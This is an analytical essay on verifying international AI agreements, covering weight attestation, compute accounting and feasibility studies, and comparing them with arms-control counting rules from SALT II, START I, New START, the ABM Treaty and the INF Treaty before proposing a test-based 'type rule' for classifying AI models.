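Attestation can cover a scaffold or filter that runs inside the protected environment if the approved list includes its hash. But many scaffolds run on a customer's computer, where the provider's hardware can't measure them. Song's first version leaves out external classifiers and compaction, which Astra's stronger set-up used. A provider could commit to the models behind them separately.

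This gap matters less if the law categorizes a system by its weights and grants permission separately for each version. A check on the weights then supports the category. To check the permission, an inspector has to examine the list of people with access and test the filters directly, for example by sending forbidden requests through the public interface.

### Looking for undeclared training

Showing that a company did *not* train something is harder, because the inspector has to account for all the computers that could have done it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports generating proofs of training in 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but a valid proof about a declared training run does not rule out a secret one.

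In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start by proposing that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately with existing technology if the owner lets the inspectors in. Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach several servers, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

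In *compute accounting*, the data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors verify a sample, for example by repeating some of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each achieving 4×10^14 operations per second, provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors verify all but 200,000 chip-hours, the rest could supply about 3×10^23 FLOP, too little for a secret training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But fine-tuning a 10^25 FLOP model with 1% of its training compute takes only 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 chip-hours. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's chip-hours.

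Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how fast data can enter and leave each group of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an external link that is fast enough to answer users but too slow for a large distributed training run. The limit would work without access to any code. By the same arithmetic, though, one such group could complete 10^23 FLOP alone in about 23 days. Inspecting compute is therefore useful against new large models but much weaker against the modest post-training that can make a test result out of date.

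Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for verifying many kinds of claim. For example, an engineer may know about a secret fine-tuning run that used too little power for anyone outside to notice.

### What is feasible now

Feasibility studies agree that the parts of a verification system exist but few are ready to withstand a government determined to cheat. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for sensitive checks. The five-year estimate deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites, but also assumes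 that governments make the effort.

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for international limits on AI development. They found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. MIRI's *Summary* of their work describes certified evaluations, in which secure hardware runs only code that both sides have approved and confirms that the tested and deployed models have the same weights. MIRI expects basic versions soon, but doubts that current chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced state. It also says that evaluators are still falling behind the models they test, so a certified test could still miss an important ability.

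Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 methods for governing models in use, based mainly on the documentation of four large providers:

| Method | Ansari's rating | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable now as descriptions | No provider signs the results cryptographically |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Two to three years | Hardware exists, but none of the four offers it through its model interface |
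| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Five to ten years | No provider offers them |

The rating for proofs dates from September 2026 and may already be too pessimistic for open models of moderate size, given Solberg's figures from November. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods as inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three, including attestation, as partial. The ratings are mostly one person's judgments, although a second rater checked seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

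A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it can demand documents and punish a company for lying. The European Commission can also request access to a model, but how much this helps depends on the kind of access. Officials using an ordinary interface can run only the statistical comparisons. With the weights and the provider's logs, they can compute hashes, recompute answers and repeat the developer's tests with better elicitation. A company that has not built the systems to produce attestation or cryptographic proofs can't supply them on demand.

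*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. An auditor in any of these states could learn little about the deployed model from a safety report alone. A useful first step would be to require the developer to include the hash of the tested weights in every evaluation report and keep a sealed log of requests. Both require few resources, and without them a later auditor has no fixed record to compare with the deployed model.

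## How did arms-control treaties count weapons by what had been tested?

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't count the warheads on the missile inside. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore classified launchers by flight tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each watch from outside. START I, signed in 1991, extended the method from launchers to warheads. New START, in force from 2011, instead counted the warheads each missile carried, which required on-site inspectors. Two other treaties, on missile defence and on ground-launched missiles, used tests to decide whether a weapon had a forbidden ability.

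### Why tests were easier to watch than silos

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) made warheads harder to count because they let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, quotes Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, who told the Senate that a country could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile. To detect the change, an inspector would have to look inside the nose of the missile or X-ray it at close range, and would have to arrive before anyone could switch the contents. Scoville doubted that either government would agree to such inspections.

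A flight test is much harder to hide. The missile carries its re-entry vehicles on a powered platform, the "bus", which turns and releases them one at a time on different paths. American radars, ships and aircraft could track this process. Ted Greenwood, whose work Potter cites, concluded that the United States could detect every long-range missile fired from Soviet test sites. The one weakness he saw was that a MIRVed missile that released its re-entry vehicles close together might look like a missile with several warheads that could not be aimed separately.

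A country could not easily skip the tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown testified that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before anyone can consider it reliable, according to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a study for the US Congress. Brown believed the United States could monitor enough of these tests to build a record of what each Soviet missile could do.

### SALT II and the type rule

SALT II (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) allowed each side at most 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers from 1981. Of those, at most 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, at most 1,200 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, including those on submarines, and at most 820 could be launchers of MIRVed land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

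To apply these limits, each side had to know which of the other's launchers were MIRVed. The two governments agreed on a *type rule* in statements attached to Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). Once a side had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, all its launchers of that type counted as MIRVed. A missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if it had also been tested with only one.

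Suppose a country has 200 launchers of one type and uses one of them to fire a MIRVed missile. All 200 now count as MIRV launchers, even if the other 199 hold missiles with a single warhead. The other side can check this by counting silos from above and keeping a record of tests. The rule may overstate the country's forces, but the country can't hide MIRVs among similar silos.

The United States had wanted this rule for years. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and bombers and 1,320 MIRVed systems (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Potter reports that Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, called the rule "non-negotiable" that same month. Under the rule, which Lowenthal summarizes as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", Soviet SS-18 missiles carrying a single large warhead would count as MIRVed because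 the Soviet Union had tested other SS-18s with MIRVs.

Launchers used only for testing or training were exempt. To keep this from becoming a loophole, the treaty barred either side from increasing their number by 15% or more, or from converting them into operational ICBM launchers.

Under the type rule, a launcher counted once whether its MIRVed missile carried three warheads or ten, so SALT II limited warhead numbers separately. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. For the Soviet RS-20, which Americans called the SS-18, the maximum was ten.

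The American Minuteman III was an awkward case because the United States had tested it with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. In the treaty documents, the United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three from then on. Satellites could not confirm that the missiles already in their silos carried no more than three.

SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Later negotiators still used its counting rules as a starting point.

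### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule works only if the two sides agree on which launchers are of the same type. They disagreed over two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In September 1976, Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the two fields had a total of 180 launchers. All were of a type that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence suggested that some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, with "no hard evidence on the mix".

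Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all other launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, but they wanted an exception for these two fields. They said that more than half of the 180 launchers there held missiles without MIRVs. If so, counting every launcher as MIRVed would include at least 91 that did not hold a MIRVed missile.

Carter raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived". He argued that launchers for MIRVed missiles had distinctive visible features, which the United States could recognise with its *national technical means* (its own satellites, radars and other monitoring equipment). He then agreed to count all the launchers in both areas anyway. He linked this decision, which he described as "quite painful",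 to Carter's statement that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on the heaviest Soviet missiles.

The final treaty documents name both areas and include all their ICBM launchers in the MIRV totals. This settled the dispute without either side proving what was in the silos. The 180 launchers took up 22% of the 820 places for MIRVed ICBMs, but the Soviet Union was still below the limit. Data agreed by the two governments for November 1978, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, list 576 Soviet launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. Even if that figure had left out both areas, adding all 180 launchers would have brought the total only to 756.

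The two sides agreed that any new or substantially altered launcher for MIRVed missiles must look different from launchers for other missiles. The requirement did not apply to construction already under way when they signed.

The United States also had an interest in how launchers were counted. Jan Lodal, whom Potter cites, considered a stricter rule that would count every launcher able to fire a MIRVed missile, whether or not anyone had tested it that way. He thought it unrealistic because silos for the American Minuteman II, which had one warhead, needed only minor changes to launch the MIRVed Minuteman III. The stricter rule would have added those silos, which the test-based rule left out, to the MIRV total.

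### Aircraft that look alike

Bombers caused a similar problem. At a Senate hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn asked how either side would know which of the other's bombers carried long-range cruise missiles. "They look the same as any other," he said. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance suggested that each side could designate the bombers that would carry them. The transcript, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), leaves out Vance's further answers at the request of the executive branch.

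The treaty again counted by type, but an aircraft that would otherwise belong to a heavy bomber type did not count if it had *functionally related observable differences*. These are visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a particular job, such as carrying out a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, though the owner could help, for instance by making an aircraft easier to photograph.

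The absence of a bomb bay would qualify as a difference that kept an aircraft from counting as a bomber, because it is visible in photographs and prevents the aircraft from dropping bombs, which a new coat of paint does not. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the Myasishchev type, which also served as a heavy bomber. It agreed to modify all of them in a qualifying way within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that they would not count as bombers.

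The standard was lower for telling cruise-missile carriers from other bombers of the same existing type, such as the B-52. Any externally observable difference was enough. An air force could add a distinctive fairing to the wings of its cruise-missile carriers, even one that had nothing to do with launching missiles. This was cheaper than rebuilding the aircraft but gave weaker assurance, because an unmarked bomber might still be able to carry the missiles after internal modifications.

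Suppose a country has 100 bombers of one type and equips 30 for long-range cruise missiles. All 100 count as cruise-missile carriers unless the 30 are visibly different from the rest, in which case only the 30 count. The country therefore has to make the difference visible if it wants the other 70 excluded.

The two governments sometimes classified a weapon by political agreement instead. The Tu-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft, closely resembled the Tu-95 bomber, but the governments agreed that it was a different type in its existing configuration and that this set no precedent.

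### Testing less than a missile can carry

Glenn also found a weakness in counting by tests. He imagined a missile whose platform had room for 50 or 75 small warheads but released only four or five in a test, so foreign observers would record the smaller number. Vance replied that nobody was likely to rely on a system they had not tested, calling it "a terribly big risk for anybody to take." Glenn still considered it a serious problem, and he had a point, since a government might accept some loss of reliability to get ten times as many warheads.

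The treaty reduced this risk by counting the release manoeuvres made by the bus, the platform that carries a missile's warheads, as well as the warheads it released. After 1 May 1979, a missile test could not include more release manoeuvres than the permitted number of warheads, even if some manoeuvres released nothing. A government could still leave places on the bus empty, but it could not legally rehearse aiming at the extra targets.

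Lowenthal's study gives the example of the SS-18 missile, for which SALT II lists a tested maximum of ten warheads. By 1982, however, the Soviet Union had reportedly tested the missile in a way that would let it release 14. Its capacity was ten or 14, depending on how an observer counted the manoeuvres in the tests.

In his 1977 conversation with Gromyko, Carter described another way around the rule. A country could test a new missile without MIRVs, then install MIRVs it had already tested on an older missile. Gromyko was surprised, because he had understood that the Americans could distinguish missiles with MIRVs from those without them in tests. He asked since when the United States had been "a technically underdeveloped country". But better radars would not have solved the problem Carter described, because the MIRVs would be installed after the tests. SALT II limited the danger by allowing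 each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light.

Observers also needed data from the tests. During a flight, a missile transmits *telemetry*, measurements that its designers use to check its performance. Lowenthal explains that analysts could detect the release of several warheads by radar, without telemetry, but relied largely on telemetry to calculate *throw-weight*, the total weight of a missile's re-entry vehicles, bus and decoys. SALT II permitted each side to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. The two sides could disagree about when that exception applied, and either could take a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that negotiated over complaints but did not rule on them.

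### START I: a fixed number of warheads for each missile

In May 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed limiting warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have at most 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, including no more than 2,500 on ICBMs. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if negotiators counted every missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with.

| Missile | Number | Warheads deployed on each | Total deployed | Total at tested maximum |
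|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine-launched) | 320 | 9 or 10 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The Minuteman III force alone would have exceeded the allowance for ICBMs. Lowenthal also thought that counting a missile with three warheads as having seven would create a perverse incentive to install the other four. The count would also force both sides to give up many launchers, leaving each with fewer targets for the other to destroy in a surprise attack, which could make such an attack more tempting.

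START I still counted the same number of warheads for every missile of a type, regardless of how many were aboard, but that number was not always the tested maximum. This method is called *attribution*. The treaty's text, as published by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers with 6,000 attributed warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. For existing types, the two governments wrote the numbers into a memorandum. They attributed three warheads to the Minuteman III, the number it was deployed with, which avoided the problem in Lowenthal's table.

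For a new type of missile, the attributed number of re-entry vehicles was the largest number with which its owner had flight-tested that type. The treaty counted both the re-entry vehicles released in a test and any release manoeuvres in which nothing was released, so a missile that released six and then made four more manoeuvres without releasing anything counted as having ten.

START I also set a minimum warhead count for many new missile types, so that a country could not obtain a low count by testing a large missile with few warheads. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms, and the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it weighs 250 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,200 kilograms, enough for 4.8 re-entry vehicles,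 so the minimum is four. The missile counts as having four warheads even if the country has tested it with only three.

The floor applied to new missiles with one re-entry vehicle and to new missiles that reused an existing design for the front section, which holds the warheads. If the front section was a fundamentally new design, the two governments had to agree whether to apply the floor. Until they did, only the tested maximum counted. Each side could have no more than two such types while the treaty was in force.

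Even with attribution, inspectors could examine deployed missiles under Article XI of START I to confirm that none carried more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number. They did not have to determine the exact total, so a missile with an attributed number of ten passed whether it carried four or ten.

### Bombers at a discount

START I counted bombers more leniently than missiles. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though the treaty let each carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each and were allowed up to 16. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry.

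For example, 160 American bombers equipped for 20 cruise missiles each could carry 3,200 missiles but would count as 1,700 warheads, with 1,500 for the first 150 bombers and 200 for the other ten. A bomber equipped only for bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

The usual argument for the discount was that bombers take hours to reach their targets and may have to get past air defences, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. START I's count of "warheads", which it capped at 6,000, therefore partly reflected how dangerous each weapon seemed. A country could have considerably more than 6,000 nuclear weapons available for its missiles and bombers and still comply.

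### How a country could lower the number

START I let a country lower its warhead count after permanently removing warheads from its missiles, but only for existing types of missile and under strict conditions. Each side could lower its total by up to 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could do so for the Minuteman III and two other types, and the Soviet Union for the submarine-launched RSM-50 and two others.

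For types other than the Minuteman III, a country could lower the number of warheads counted by no more than four per missile and 500 in total. If it lowered the number by more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and install a new one, so that crews could not put the missing warheads back in a crisis. The Minuteman III needed a new platform after any reduction.

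ICBMs of the same type but with different attributed numbers could not share a base, so inspectors never had to work out which missiles at a base had the lower limit. Once a country had lowered the number for an ICBM other than the Minuteman III, it also could not give any new type of ICBM a higher number than the lowest it had set in this way. This stopped a government from lowering its count by removing warheads from one missile and then building a new missile to carry them.

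### New START: counting what is on the missile

START I counted some launchers as deployed even though they held no ballistic missiles. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples. After the United States deactivated its Peacekeeper ICBM, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 launch tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted to other uses, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

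New START, signed in April 2010, counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side could also have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors counted a missile's warheads as the number of re-entry vehicles actually on it. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the missile and its warheads no longer counted toward the deployed limits, but the silo still counted toward the 800.

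The limit of 800 addressed *breakout*, the danger that a country could quickly deploy far more weapons than the treaty allowed. A state with hundreds of empty silos and spare missiles could load the missiles into the silos in a crisis. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian think tank, considers this limit one of the Russian negotiators' major accomplishments.

Each side needed much more information to count what was really there. It had to notify the other whenever it installed or removed a missile, and every missile had a unique identifier that both sides tracked in a shared database. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At an ICBM base, the hosts told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design,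 as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Telemetry lost much of its purpose under these rules. According to the PIR Center, the United States initially wanted an unlimited exchange of test data, but Russian negotiators objected that the data would not verify any specific provision of the new treaty. Their objection follows from the change in counting rules, which no longer based a missile's warhead count on the most warheads it had released in a test. The final treaty provided for an exchange of data on at most five launches a year.

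New START still made an exception for bombers, counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have come to about zero. A force of 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads, although it might have been able to carry more than 1,000.

Both sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspections, the two sides could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but neither could check how many warheads were on the other's missiles.

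### One hundred missiles under three treaties

Suppose a country builds 100 land-based missiles of a new type. It has flight-tested the type with ten re-entry vehicles but puts only four on each missile. SALT II would count 100 launchers of MIRVed missiles, START I would count 1,000 warheads, and New START would count 400.

Under START I, this country could not reduce its count of 1,000 warheads by promising to keep six places empty on each missile, because only existing missile types qualified for a lower number. If the missile were an existing type with an attributed number of ten, the country could lower that number by four, to six. It would have to replace the platform on all 100 missiles, and its total would then be 600. START I had no procedure for lowering the total to the 400 warheads actually deployed.

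The next table shows what happens to each count if the country later adds warheads or takes missiles out for repair.

| Situation | SALT II: MIRVed launchers | START I: warheads | New START: warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four warheads on each of 100 missiles | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Country adds six warheads to every missile | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Country instead removes 30 missiles for repair at the same base | 100 | 1,000 | 280 |

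To verify the SALT II figure, the other side needs to count launchers and observe at least one MIRVed test of the type, which it can do without entering the country. For START I, it needs a record of the largest number of warheads released in any test, and occasional inspections to confirm that no missile carries more than ten. For New START, it needs to know where every missile is and how many warheads are on it, and this information becomes out of date whenever a crew opens a silo.

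Cheating is also easiest under New START. If the country secretly puts extra warheads on ten of the 100 missiles, an inspector who picks one missile at random has a 10% chance of choosing one of those ten. Under START I, adding the warheads would not be cheating unless a missile carried more than ten, because the treaty would already count each missile as carrying ten.

New START rewards restraint. A country that installs four warheads on a missile instead of ten can use the difference to keep other weapons under the limit, but the country can put the other six back later. START I counts those six places from the beginning, so it protects better against a sudden increase but gives the country less reason to leave them empty.

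### Missile defence and the "ABM mode"

Tests also helped define the weapons that treaties banned or limited to small numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range kind that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other. It did not restrict defences against aircraft, but a good anti-aircraft missile might also be able to shoot down a ballistic missile's warhead.

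Article VI therefore prohibited both countries from giving other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". This treaty also had a type rule in Article II, which restricted an interceptor if a country had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode".

The treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the United States gave examples in a unilateral statement, including a test of an interceptor against a target that followed the path of a strategic ballistic missile and a test at an altitude unsuited to shooting down aircraft. In both, the test conditions determined the classification, whatever the owner said the interceptor was for.

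By the 1990s, the United States was developing interceptors for shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. These interceptors were lawful if they could not stop strategic missiles, but no sharp line separated the two kinds of defence. In September 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that barred testing the interceptors against missiles that travelled faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. An ICBM's warhead travels at about 7 kilometres per second.

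Under the agreements, the parties would accept that an interceptor complied with the ABM Treaty if it flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its tests stayed within the target limits. Faster interceptors had to meet the same target limits, but doing so did not automatically settle whether they complied. This was sensible, because an interceptor designed for great speed might do well against an ICBM even if its owner had never tested it against one.

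Both sides could observe whether tests stayed within the target limits. A target's speed is easier to measure than an interceptor's likely performance against a target it has never faced. However, the limits restricted how confident a country could be in its interceptor more than what the interceptor could physically do. Nobody found out how well the limits would work, because the agreements never entered into force. The Clinton administration did not submit them to the Senate, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

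### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered ballistic missiles, which follow an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. The ban did not apply to missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

Article VII set different range rules for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a country could not make a long-range cruise missile legal by stopping every test after 400 kilometres. But outsiders could not learn the full range from a short test alone. They would have to estimate the missile's fuel capacity and efficiency or observe a longer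 flight.

SALT II had combined both approaches for cruise missiles launched from aircraft, with a boundary of 600 kilometres. It also defined range as the distance a missile could fly before its fuel ran out, but it counted any missile tested beyond 600 kilometres as capable of exceeding that limit. Shorter tests did not prove that a missile was under the limit.

The INF Treaty also had an exception for testing. A country could launch a sea-based or air-based cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was at a test site, was used only for tests, and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. Without this exception, developers of a naval missile would have had to do all long-range tests at sea.

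The exception became central to a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty, and later named this missile. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said he believed Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then flown the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

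Each kind of test could look lawful on its own, because the long flights resembled trials of a naval missile and the short ones resembled trials of a permitted ground-launched missile. If Coats was right that the same missile made both, it was a ground-launched missile able to fly a forbidden distance, and the exception did not apply. The case against Russia therefore depended on showing that both sets of tests used the same missile.

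Russia denied the accusation and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military representatives. The display did little to settle the question, because observers could not determine the missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States did not publish the tracking data behind its claim, so independent analysts could not check the claim either.

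People's views of the evidence also reflect how much they trust the two governments. Schneider (2026), of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, treats the violation as confirmed and as part of a long record of Soviet and Russian non-compliance. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so neither side had a treaty right to examine the missile by the time of the dispute. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

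## Could a treaty count AI models in the same way?

No published treaty proposal appears to count AI models the way SALT II counted launchers or START I counted warheads. The existing drafts limit training compute and give tests a supporting role, because negotiators can define compute in advance and inspectors can check it. A treaty could still use a type rule for models, counting every copy at the highest capability level that any copy has reached in a test. This rule would handle changes to tools and filters well, but it would reward developers for not testing unless the treaty made tests compulsory or assumed a high level until a test showed otherwise.

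### What the proposals limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds people at every mental task until they can do so safely. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must give written approval before training starts, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

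The draft separately caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the cap is 1% of the original compute. This limit would block large-scale reinforcement learning, but most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1%. The cap also seems to apply to each run separately, so two runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would both be lawful if the inspectors approved them.

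Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" this before training. They want to prevent a dangerous model from existing, so a test of the finished model would come too late. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body may still test models from permitted runs to decide whether the thresholds need changing, and it may pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

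A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods too, and this restriction is probably its most controversial part.

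*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that relies more on tests and uses compute only to select models for audit. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would examine each selected model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set the compute threshold. The proposals the paper reviews would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

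*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such limits should end. The paper assumes a compute cap like MIRI's, which the parties raise in steps as they become better prepared for advanced AI. They would have five years to agree on the conditions for raising it, with a possible two-year extension, and a state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke thinks limits on capability might not need such conditions, because they would address the danger directly. The obstacle is that there is no "adversarially robust specification" of capability levels, a definition that still works when someone tries to get around it.

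| Proposal | What compute decides | What tests decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Which runs are banned or need approval | Whether to change the thresholds or pause a run |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Which models need an audit | Whether development may continue |
| Finke | How large a run may be | Possibly, when to raise the cap |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists regular testing of frontier models among the rules a treaty might contain, but it defines a "frontier model" as one trained with large-scale compute.

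### A type rule for models

Finke describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI, but neither Finke nor the other proposals borrow its counting rules. The new rule below adapts them, but nobody has negotiated it or tried it out.

- *Type.* A type consists of a registered set of weights, every copy of it, and every set of weights that someone makes from it by further training, compression or merging.
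- *Attribution.* Every member of a type counts at the highest level that any member has reached in a test, whatever tools or safeguards surround it on a given day.
- *Reduction.* The level falls only after a procedure that the other parties can verify.

In the notation used for evaluated capability, the level of a type *T* with a testing budget *B* is

*L(T, B) = the highest level reached by s(m, c) in any completed test of a model m in T, in a configuration c within B.*

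Unlike *E*, this uses only tests that someone has run, so the parties can read the level from a shared register.

Suppose a treaty grades cyber ability by the score on a joint test. Scores below 40 are Level 1, and Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at 40, 70 and 85. Evaluators test one model with three sets of tools, and two customers later fine-tune copies of it.

| Test, in order | Score | Level of that version alone | Level of every copy under the type rule |
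|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, chat window only | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Original weights, with a sandbox for running code | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| Original weights, in an agent scaffold with web access | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned for customer service, same scaffold | 62 | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned for hacking, same scaffold | 88 | 4 | 4 |

After the third test, the developer could withdraw the scaffold and sell only the chat product, and every copy would still count at Level 3. SALT II treated silos in the same way. The case for this approach is stronger with AI models, because someone with the weights could put the scaffold back in an afternoon. A rule modelled on New START would count the chat product at Level 1, but inspectors would have to know every day which tools each copy could use.

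The last row is harder to defend. One customer trained a copy to hack, and every customer-service bot built on the same weights moved to Level 4. This makes sense if the extra training took little compute, because anyone holding another copy could repeat it, but it makes little sense if it took half as much compute as training the original model. The rule should therefore let a descendant raise the level of its relatives only if the extra training fits within the budget *B*. A descendant that exceeds *B* would start a new type and count at its own level.

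The owner of the customer-service version might want to lower it to Level 2. START I sometimes required a country to destroy the platform that held a missile's warheads before lowering the missile's warhead count. Similarly, the model's owner could train away the dangerous ability, and evaluators from the other side would try to restore it. They would need permission to train the model, because Taylor and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by training on a single correct demonstration. If the evaluators could not restore the ability within the agreed budget, the new weights would count as Level 2.

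A reduction would leave the old weights in place. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a platform, but they can't confirm that every copy of a file is gone. For an open-weight model, a reduction would achieve almost nothing, because anyone could go back to the earlier version.

### The incentive not to test

Missile builders needed flight tests before they could trust a weapon, and other countries could watch the flights by radar. An AI developer can run its tests inside a data centre, where they look much like any other work. It can also learn a lot about a model from ordinary use without ever testing the ability that a treaty restricts. Under the bare type rule, an untested model has no level, so a government trying to stay below a ceiling would do best to test as little as possible. Everyone could then know less about the most capable models than they would without the treaty.

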